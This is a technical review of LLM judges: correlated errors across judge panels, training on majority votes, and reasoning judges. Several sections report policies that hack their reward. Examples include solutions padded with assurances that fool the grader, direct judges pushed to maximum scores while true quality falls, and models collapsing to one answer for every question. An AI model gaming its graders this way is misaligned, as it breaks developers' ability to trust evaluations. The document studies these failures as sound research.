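For a given claim, repeated calls to one judge are independent, since each is a fresh draw from the same distribution of verdicts. Their errors are correlated across a set of claims because the judge is more error-prone on some claims than on others. As the number of calls grows, the vote on each claim converges on the verdict the judge gives most often for it. *Best-of-∞* (2025) studies this limit.

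Voting over repeated samples helps less when the verdicts vary less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled judges repeatedly on LLMBar, a set of response pairs designed to mislead them. For models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the correlation between calls was 0.944 to 0.972, which makes five calls equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, still below chance. Models from the Chinese developer MiniMax varied more, with correlations of 0.664 to 0.706, but five calls were still equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent votes.

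Sampling many times can help somewhat more when the grader gives marks, because a sum of many marks can separate two summaries that both usually score 7. DeepSeek's reward model, from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), adds up as many as 32 sampled scores. In one version, a second model first discards the half of the samples it rates worst. DeepSeek trained this second model to recognise correct critiques, so any improvement from the filter may come from that training and not from the extra samples.

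### Panels of different models

Combining different models can outvote an answer that one of them prefers, which taking more samples from that model cannot do. Zhang and Amini (2026), in *Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling*, give an example from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The problem asks how many paths across an 8 × 8 grid change direction exactly four times, and the correct answer is 294. In 25 attempts each, Google's Gemma 3 12B most often answered 1225 (24% of attempts, against 20% for 294), and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick most often answered 810 (52%, against 44% for 294). If we pool all 50 attempts, 294 leads with 32%, followed by 810 with 28%. That margin is only two answers, on a problem chosen as an illustration, but the mechanism is sound.

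It works because the two models favoured different wrong numbers. But a judge that can only accept or reject has just one possible wrong verdict. If every judge on a panel gives that verdict more than half the time, the pooled votes will favour it too. So a panel can correct a yes-or-no verdict only where some of its judges are already right more often than not.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a related trade-off for reasoning problems. Compared with a panel of different but equally accurate models, resampling one model can give a more trustworthy confidence signal but a less accurate answer, because the model consistently repeats its own mistakes.

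A developer can also weight the mixture by calling some models more often than others. Zhang and Amini study how to learn these weights. Their method needs questions with known answers, so any advantage over an equal mixture depends on having those answers.

### Nine judges worth two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far a real panel falls short of Condorcet's ideal. The nine judges were models from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, a task known as natural language inference. The gold label for each pair was the majority answer of 100 people.

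The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so *n*<sub>eff</sub> = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. Kohli simulated nine independent judges with the same error rates as the real ones, estimating those rates separately for each gold label and for three levels of difficulty. The majority of the simulated judges was right about 94% of the time.

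The missing 22 points come from errors that the judges shared. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9% of the time, so about one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong. With independent judges of the same quality, it would be about one in 5,000.

Kohli found much the same on two more inference datasets and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses.

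| Dataset | φ | *n*<sub>eff</sub> | Majority of nine | Best judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. One standard method estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone, and another weights judges by their accuracy on gold labels. These two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real majority and the simulated one. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised φ to 0.456 on the main test and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%.

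Comparing the panel with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, since Kohli needed gold labels to identify that judge. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main test, so a developer without labels who picked one at random should expect to score 4.5 points below the majority vote.

### How much of the correlation is real

The gold labels are a weak point in this study, because many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous. Of the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the data on which people disagreed most. If a label is arbitrary, judges who all gave a reasonable answer can all be marked wrong. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove more generally that independent noise in the gold standard looks exactly like an error that all the judges share.

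Kohli's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Ten human labels, drawn independently from the actual spread of human answers to each item, were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three inference datasets. These simulated people's errors are correlated only because the items are ambiguous, and the same formula gives them a φ of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. On this comparison, ambiguity could account for between a fifth and a half of the models' correlation, and the rest needs another explanation. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

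Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same three inference tasks and compared the spread of their verdicts with the full spread of human answers, so a judge could get some credit for a minority view that many people held. By that standard, the panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 human labels, depending on the task. Scored against a single gold label, it was worth about two votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges were.

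The shortage of independent votes is real, though smaller than in the headline result. Kohli's study also has a limit that better labels would not fix. It did not train a policy on the panel's votes, so its results only cover text that had not been optimised to score well with the panel.

### Shared errors in other studies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, comparing more than 350 models, most of them now old. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, mostly of ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some excess is unsurprising, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But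 accurate models shared more of their errors than inaccurate ones did, even when they came from different companies, which is more worrying for panels.

Kim and colleagues also used the strongest model from each company to judge the other models. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own mistakes. They underrated models more accurate than themselves. A policy trained with such a judge would receive undeserved credit while it is less accurate than the judge and undeserved penalties if it becomes more accurate.

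Newer models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best. A few of the hardest questions were unfair because they depended on a document the models never received or, in one case, contained a misprint.

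Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group collectively knows the answers. This inference is too generous, because fifteen random guesses among four options would include a correct one about 98.7% of the time.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A panel of ten older judges (five small open-weight models with two prompts each) had an error correlation of 0.18 and was equivalent to 3.75 independent votes, but its majority vote was right 60.3% of the time, counting ties as errors.

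A few wrong gold labels can make models appear to converge on the same misconceptions as they improve, even if their errors are independent. Suppose two judges are each right 96% of the time and err independently, and 4% of the gold labels are wrong. Each judge will then appear to be right about 92% of the time, and their measured errors will have a correlation of about 0.46. The 4% figure is an illustration, not an estimate of RewardBench's error rate. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change, but they ran that check on the ten weaker judges, who make enough real errors to hide the effect.

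Judges of different designs may still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev, a commercial model that returns only a probability for each permitted verdict, with ordinary language-model judges on rubric criteria that people had also marked. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, a second model of the same type as Jev, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Combining verdicts in a jury never did significantly better than using the best single judge.

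Some of these repeated errors may again reflect disagreement about the task. On benchmarks with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that raters also followed conventions missing from the written criteria. A panel cannot recover such a convention by voting, but a sentence added to the rubric might supply it.

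### What happens when a policy trains against a panel

Before language-model judges were common, researchers tried to defend against reward hacking with panels of reward models, which are networks trained on human comparisons to output a score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained several reward models and combined their scores cautiously. A later paper, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), describes two of the rules for combining them. One uses the lowest score that any model gives, and the other subtracts a penalty when the scores vary widely. Both make it harder for a policy to score well by exploiting a quirk of one grader.

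Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models beat single ones, and that they worked better when the members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But the policy still learned to produce outputs that every member overrated, because the members made similar errors.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, reached the same result with language-model judges. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school maths, with a reward based on how likely a grader was to answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model graded its own solutions, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept climbing. Its solutions filled with assurances that the answer was the only logical one. The researchers then averaged the model's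 verdict with those of three others, from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, and most of the graders endorsed the wrong solutions. Including the reference answer, which is outside information, in 1% of the grading prompts largely prevented the collapse.

Afrin and Shihab give a simple model of why this happens. Write judge *j*'s error on an output as *c* + *u*<sub>j</sub>, where *c* is common to all the judges and *u*<sub>j</sub> belongs to one. When *J* judges' scores are averaged, the error has variance

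Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*.

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. When the system picks the highest-scoring of *K* outputs, the chosen output's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2*v* ln *K*) on average, apart from any constant offset. Here *v* is the variance of the average error, and the bound assumes that the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution.

Suppose both variances are 1 on the summary grader's ten-point scale. One judge choosing among 8 summaries can then overstate the winner's quality by up to 2.9 points on average, and nine judges by up to 2.1. With 42 summaries, the limit for nine judges rises to 2.9, the same as for one judge with 8. A panel therefore allows only a limited amount of safe optimisation, and a long training run can exceed it. This calculation covers selection from a fixed distribution; training a policy also changes the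 distribution, which can raise *v*.

Disagreement among the judges does not reveal *c* either. If the true quality of every output were lower by some amount and the common error were larger by the same amount, every judge would give the same scores. Telling the two cases apart requires a gold label or an assumption from outside the panel.

### What panels are good for

Panels are still useful because they remove random error and protect a developer who has no labels from picking a bad judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that average bias fell steadily as panels grew from one judge to five, and that adding the second judge helped most. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, combined 21 judge configurations. Although they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, the panel outperformed every member.

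Disagreement among judges also suggests that a verdict is less reliable, though a unanimous verdict can still be wrong. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right 90.9% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 63.1% of the time when it was split. A developer who can afford only a few outside checks could use them on the split decisions.

Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, tested something close to this on code by replacing one judge's vote with evidence from running the program's tests. The swap left the effective number of votes essentially unchanged, but it raised accuracy by 10.4 to 23.3 points on decisions with a one-vote margin, the only ones a single vote can flip. The improvement came from the exact check, not from the panel, though the panel's votes showed which decisions the check could change. The method does not correct unanimous mistakes. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses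 those for factual claims. When a panel's members tend to miss the same errors, it sends their approvals to a verifier that consults evidence.

### Making judges more independent

Halving the correlation between nine judges (φ) from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise their effective votes from 2.2 to 3.5. Changing the prompt style does little to lower the correlation, since Hossain and colleagues found that judges with the same style of prompt were no more correlated than judges with different styles. They also trained two judges from the same model with different random seeds. The two had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and the second added only 0.11 effective votes to the panel.

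Using judges from different companies has a mixed record. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and only 0.34 across families. In Kohli's panel, the two same-family pairs averaged about 0.44 and the cross-family pairs 0.39, and the most correlated pair was a cross-family one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93.

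Mixing strong and weak judges adds independent votes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six frontier ones, the panel went from 1.88 effective votes to 3.83, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. That was still below the 93.3% of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because weaker judges also make more errors. Li and colleagues had better results, but they needed human labels to choose which judges to swap. Starting from panels of the five or seven most accurate judges, they replaced at most two that duplicated the others with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

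Giving the judges different evidence is more promising. For the summary of the drug trial, one judge could search the trial registry, another could rerun the analysis on the patient data, and a third could be a human statistician. Their errors would have different causes, which using models from different companies does not guarantee by itself. Any gain would then come partly from outside information.

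## Training on majority votes

A majority vote can also serve as the training signal. In the simplest version, the policy being trained answers each question *n* times, a program finds the most common final answer, and training rewards every response that ends in that answer. Nobody supplies a reference answer, so the amplification consists entirely of sampling.

Write *y*<sub>ij</sub> for the *j*th response to question *i*, and *a*(*y*<sub>ij</sub>) for its final answer. Let *g*<sub>i</sub> be the reference answer to the question and *m*<sub>i</sub> the most common answer among the *n* responses. The two rewards are

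gold reward: *r*<sub>ij</sub> = 1 if *a*(*y*<sub>ij</sub>) = *g*<sub>i</sub>, and 0 otherwise;

vote reward: *r*<sub>ij</sub> = 1 if *a*(*y*<sub>ij</sub>) = *m*<sub>i</sub>, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the correct answer is 12, and in eight attempts the policy answers 15 four times, 12 three times and 7 once. The gold reward gives 1 to the three correct answers, while the vote reward gives 1 to the four answers of 15. The update compares each response's reward with the average for its question, so training on the vote makes 15 more likely and 12 less likely.

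### Better than its own vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call this method test-time reinforcement learning because they trained on the test's own questions, without the answers. For each question they took a vote over 64 responses and trained on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised for mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On graduate-level science questions it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

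Much of this improvement could be sharpening, with the policy learning to give its most common answer nearly every time. But sharpening alone would not raise accuracy above that of the original vote. The majority of 64 answers was right on 66.4% of the MATH-500 problems before training and 85.2% afterwards. After training, single answers were also more accurate than the original vote.

On one question considered alone, this should not happen. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that if the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more likely, its probability converges to 1. If an update went as far as its objective allows, an answer with probability *p* would move to

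*p*e<sup>1/β</sup> / (*p*e<sup>1/β</sup> + 1 − *p*),

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 64% and then to 83%, whether it is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and predicts reward hacking whenever the most common answer is wrong.

Taking more samples doesn't help, because it only makes the vote more likely to produce the policy's usual answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a developer generally can't tell a wrong majority from a right one without outside supervision.

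Zuo and colleagues offer a partial explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority vote was right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of responses received the same reward that a gold label would have given them. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the majority answer even when that answer was wrong, so they correctly received a reward of zero. But on questions where the majority was wrong, every response that received a reward of 1 was also wrong, and the update reinforces those responses.

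Some of the improvement probably came simply from learning to finish an answer, which would help on every question. Zuo and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of those at the middle level. Its responses to the easiest ones averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens. A model that does worse on the easiest problems than on harder ones is likely failing to stop, or to state its answer in a form the program can read.

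He and colleagues tested directly whether learning carries over between questions. They trained a small Qwen3 model on one maths problem at a time, rewarding its confidence in an answer instead of agreement among answers. On 22 of 25 problems, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, right or wrong. They then trained it on six problems where its most confident response was usually wrong, again one at a time, and tested it on two others. Its answers to both changed from wrong to right. But the researchers had not picked these two problems at random. In the earlier runs, the model's most confident response to each had usually been right, so it was already close to solving them.

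### How wrong labels cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the single question is the wrong unit of analysis. Training computes a gradient for each question, the direction in which to change the weights, and adds up the gradients across a batch. The vote and the gold label give different gradients only on questions where the majority is wrong.

In batches of at least 64 questions, a question's own gradient produced less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. By a first-order estimate, the vote-based update still made correct answers more likely for 82% of these questions, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong label.

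The vote-based update can depart from the gold update in two ways. Shrinkage means that it moves less far in the gold direction, much as if the developer had lowered the learning rate. Misdirection means that it also moves sideways, changing the model in ways that gold labels would not. Let *R* be the size of the sideways part divided by the size of the gold update. In a batch of *B* questions,

*R*² = ε × (*s*<sub>e</sub>²/*s*<sub>g</sub>²) × (1 + (ε*B* − 1)ρ<sub>e</sub>) / (1 + (*B* − 1)ρ<sub>g</sub>).

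Here ε is the share of questions where the majority vote is wrong. The typical size of the sideways error on one such question is *s*<sub>e</sub>, and ρ<sub>e</sub> measures how much these errors point the same way across questions. The corresponding quantities for the gold gradients are *s*<sub>g</sub> and ρ<sub>g</sub>.

Suppose 30% of the majorities are wrong, errors and gold gradients are the same size, and ρ<sub>g</sub> is 0.02. If the errors have no common direction (ρ<sub>e</sub> = 0), *R* falls from 0.48 with 16 questions to 0.22 with 256 and 0.04 with 10,000. If the errors are as aligned with each other as the gold gradients are (ρ<sub>e</sub> = 0.02), *R* is 0.35 with 256 questions and stays above 0.30 at any batch size.

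Every wrong majority is a shared error in the sense that it recurs across samples, so more voting doesn't remove it. Its effect on training depends on whether the errors also follow a pattern across questions. In Qwen3-4B they did not. The average alignment between errors on different questions was 0.0002 to 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward, while the alignment for gold gradients was 0.007 to 0.022.

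### Random and patterned errors

To compare the two updates, Wilson and colleagues used the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Even two gold updates had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84 when they came from different questions, because each question adds its own noise. The researchers therefore divided the questions into halves and calculated

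*c* = *X*/√(*YZ*).

*X* is the cosine between the vote update on one half and the gold update on the other. *Y* is the cosine between the gold updates on the two halves, and *Z* is the cosine between the vote updates on the two halves. The corrected value *c* estimates what the cosine between the vote and gold updates would be with unlimited questions.

The estimate was between 0.997 and 1.013 for five models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Sampling error can push it above 1. The estimate is most precise for Qwen3-1.7B, with a 95% interval of 0.988 to 1.006. For Llama-3.2-3B, the interval extends down to 0.92, so the angle could be as large as 23 degrees.

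Wilson and colleagues then corrupted the gold labels to see which kinds of error matter. They reversed labels at random in one set of tests, and in another they reversed a similar share by a rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B, along with those for some other rewards.

| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Corrected cosine with gold |
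|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Gold labels, random reversals | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Gold labels, random reversals | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Gold labels, reversals by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Gold labels, reversals by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Gold labels, reversals by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Learned reward model | not applicable | 0.982 |
| Response length alone | not applicable | −0.415 |

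Random reversals shrank the update but did not change its direction. The length rule made about as many errors but turned the update entirely away from the gold direction. The learned reward model's update was about 11 degrees off the gold update, a small but measurable difference. A larger batch would not remove this difference, because the reward model's preferences apply to every question. These measurements come from the start of training, before the policy could exploit the reward model.

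Wilson and colleagues used gold labels to select the questions for their comparison between votes and gold. They left out questions on which every response was right or every response was wrong, since the gold update is zero there. For Qwen3-4B, putting these questions back left the corrected cosine at 0.985 but raised the misdirection within the batch from 0.43 to 0.75. A developer without gold labels would have to include these questions in training.

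### What this does to the circularity objection

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on votes and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66 (20%), whereas resampling alone changes 7%. Almost none of the test problems were in the training data, so the corrections probably came from what the model learned on other problems.

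A model can learn from its own votes to answer a question it usually gets wrong, because a method it applies correctly on most questions can carry over to that one. The informational form of the objection holds in the narrow sense that the votes contain no outside information about which answers are right. But critics wrongly infer from this that such learning is impossible, so this form of the objection is too strong for errors scattered across unrelated questions.

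The artificial length rule stands for errors that follow a pattern. A model that reads a hazard ratio of 0.7 as a 70% fall in risk will probably read 0.8 as an 80% fall in the next trial. Each wrong label shifts the weights in the same direction, and a larger batch only makes that shift more consistent. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail on widespread misconceptions like this, but they did not test any. Their evidence comes from the length rule, and all their questions were mathematical.

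Transfer between questions was also modest. On all of MATH-500, 20 steps of training on votes raised the accuracy of single answers by 24 points but the accuracy of a 64-answer majority by only 2.6 points. Training on gold labels raised them by 26 and 10 points. So most of the gain from training on votes came from the policy learning to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by a vote. The larger rise in Zuo and colleagues' experiment came from a different model that trained on the test questions themselves.

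An accumulation of small errors may partly explain why gold training ends ahead even if the two updates point the same way at every step. The vote's errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, far below the 0.40 for gold updates but above zero, so they added up slightly faster than random noise would. Doubling the batch did not close the gap. Wilson and colleagues present the match as local, and a local match is weak evidence of where a long run ends up.

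### When training collapses

Accuracy often collapses in longer runs. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes over three sets of maths problems. On two of them, vote training reached about the same peak accuracy as training with gold labels. On DAPO, a set of some 17,000 harder problems, accuracy on other tests rose as fast as with gold labels for 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the vote reward rose sharply. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text, followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

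A model that answers 0 to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum vote reward. This is also the most systematic error possible, because a single change to the weights raises the reward on every question. Errors that start out scattered can therefore become systematic during training. Wilson and colleagues' main runs covered about 6,700 questions, and Shafayat and colleagues' model had trained on 6,400 to 9,600 when its accuracy peaked, so the favourable measurements may come from the stage before a collapse.

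The collapse occurs in more than one setup. He et al. tuned the settings of five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs, and accuracy eventually declined under nearly all of them. The most stable run lasted about 1,000 steps. Among the rewards based on confidence, one led to ever shorter responses and two led to repetitive text.

The choice of model matters too. Rahman, Shen and colleagues found that only the maths-specialised Qwen improved with vote rewards among the Qwen and Llama models they tested (*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, 2026). A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as its responses converged on a single output. Even these experiments used some outside information, because the researchers used reference answers to select questions that each model solved sometimes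 but not always.

In a separate test, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the gold labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer. The Qwen models still improved on maths and science when 70% of the labels were wrong, while Llama models got worse when 50% or more were wrong. Wrong labels alone evidently don't cause a collapse. These labels differ between questions, so a policy that always answers 0 would get very little reward.

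The same reasoning may explain why training was much more stable when Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every question and kept those labels throughout. This method needed no gold labels and reached a similar accuracy. Fixed labels prevent the policy from changing its own targets, but the policy also learns less from them. When Wilson and colleagues relabelled responses from step 20 with the original model's votes, the resulting update moved only 63% as far in the gold direction as a true gold update, compared with 98% for fresh votes. The two sets of labels were almost equally accurate.

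Other ways to avoid collapse restrict the training or bring in outside information:

- Stopping early preserves the peak accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues found the right moment with gold labels for 1% of the DAPO problems.
- Training only on the third of the problems with the clearest majorities delayed the collapse and needed no gold labels. It also leaves out the hard problems.
- Small sets of questions are safer. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon settled on an answer to each and had nothing further to learn from the votes, which may be why test-time reinforcement learning looked so stable.
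- Rahman and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked solutions with verified answers, after which vote training did improve it. The solutions supplied knowledge before the loop began.

A developer can also use more of the information in the votes. The winning label alone does not show whether the vote was 60 to 4 or 33 to 31, and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this loss of information formally. Wang and colleagues make the updates more cautious when the vote is close, and their method matched or beat the best earlier one in 24 of 30 comparisons. This caution does not protect against a confident wrong majority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding a popular wrong answer gives it a larger share of the next vote. The paper proposes checking answers with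 an external tool, so that the correction no longer comes from the votes alone.

### Voting on open-ended work

A program can count votes only if it can tell when two answers are the same. Eight summaries of a drug trial will be eight different texts, so each will get one vote.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, replace exact matches with similarity of meaning. A separate embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. After discarding outliers, the method scores response *j* by its average similarity to the others,

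*S*<sub>j</sub> = (1/*N*) Σ sim(*a*<sub>j</sub>, *a*<sub>k</sub>), summing over *k* ≠ *j*,

where *N* is the number of remaining responses. Training then teaches the policy to prefer the response with the highest score to the one with the lowest.

Jiang and colleagues tried this on translation and summarisation with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On news summaries, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the wording of a reference summary, rose from 16.4 to 20.7. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score barely changed, from 20.68 to 20.72, but it fell to 0.08 when the model trained on its own scores as a judge. When the researchers reversed the preferences, the models usually ended up worse than before training, so similarity carries some information about quality. Using the similarity scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning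 gave results that varied noticeably from run to run.

The embedding model adds outside information about which texts are similar, but neither it nor ROUGE-L measures whether a text is true. Both would score two summaries of the drug trial as almost identical if the only difference were that one reported a 30% fall in deaths and the other 70%. If most of the policy's summaries gave the wrong figure, the few accurate ones would probably score slightly lower because they differ from the majority.

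## Graders that reason for longer

Unlike a similarity score, a judge can check a summary's figures against the trial's table if it takes the time. A direct judge reads the paper and the summary and gives its mark at once. A reasoning judge first writes out its working, where it can build on earlier results such as 84/120 = 0.7, and then bases its mark on both the working and what it read.

Many recent models can reason before judging without special training, but developers usually get better judges by training them. In imitation, the judge learns to reproduce another model's working and marks. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own working and earns a reward when the mark is close to a label. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used both. On a scale from 0 to 9, a judge that gave the mark *ŝ* when the label was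 *s* earned

1 − (*ŝ* − *s*)²/81,

or −1 if its mark was invalid. A judge that gives 7 when the label is 9 earns about 0.95, whether its working was sound or not. The labels have to come from people or from another model, so a trained reasoning judge usually contains outside information before it grades anything.

The extra compute can go into longer reasoning, repeated verdicts or a larger model. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to reason at three lengths. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, its agreement with the labels was 79.9 with an average of 43 tokens of reasoning, 86.0 with 200 and 89.3 with 982. Repeating the verdict seems to help less. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports only modest gains from a majority vote over 5 or 16 verdicts by a reasoning judge. A larger judge is often more accurate too,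 but part of its advantage may be knowledge that the policy lacks, which is outside information rather than amplification.

### The judge's lead over the policy

The policy can reason too. Most of the judge's lead in Zhou's experiment came from a format that kept the policy from reasoning.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect more broadly in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models, most of them now old, write solutions to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, and then judge one another's solutions. The judges reasoned before each verdict and did not see the known answers, which were used only to score the judges. When stronger models wrote the solutions, the judges caught a much smaller share of the wrong solutions. A stronger judge did not always help. When the solutions came from a strong model, GPT-4o was hardly more useful for filtering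 them than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

*Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), includes a more extreme case, in which a judge without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's errors but only 17% of a strong model's. Suppose a weak policy gets 50 of 100 claims wrong and a strong one gets 20 wrong. At those rates, the judge approves 16 of the weak policy's wrong claims and about 17 of the strong policy's. The strong policy is far more accurate, but the judge approves most of its remaining errors. The judge can even be at a disadvantage, as Davidson and colleagues cite work in which models were better at producing answers than at verifying them.

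To keep the judge ahead of the policy, a developer therefore has to make the judge reason for longer as the policy improves, or improve the judge itself.

### Training policies against reasoning judges

Liu and colleagues tested whether reasoning judges remain reliable when a policy trains against them on open-ended instructions. They used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, a stand-in for gold labels. It scored about 164,000 responses, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those scores. The direct judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and the reasoning judges 1.7 to 8 billion. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. Later reinforcement learning mainly reduced malformed outputs, from 5–10% to under 1%.

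Three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, then trained for up to 1,200 steps on rewards from the judges. During training, the gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new instructions. None of the policies reasoned before responding, which gave the reasoning judges an advantage that would shrink against a policy that did.

Every policy trained with a direct judge ended up hacking the reward. Its scores from the training judge rose, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while its scores from the gold judge fell. With larger direct judges, the gold-judge scores peaked higher and fell later, but neither the largest judge nor a penalty for moving away from the original policy prevented the fall.

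Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from the gold judge, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge got worse as training went on, though less severely than those trained with a direct judge of the same size.

Further tests showed that reasoning alone was not enough. An untrained 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced little improvement. Policies hacked judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, without the gold judge's reasoning, much as they hacked the direct judges. Liu and colleagues also gave a direct judge rubrics that the gold judge had written for each instruction. This raised its agreement with the gold judge, but the policy still hacked it.

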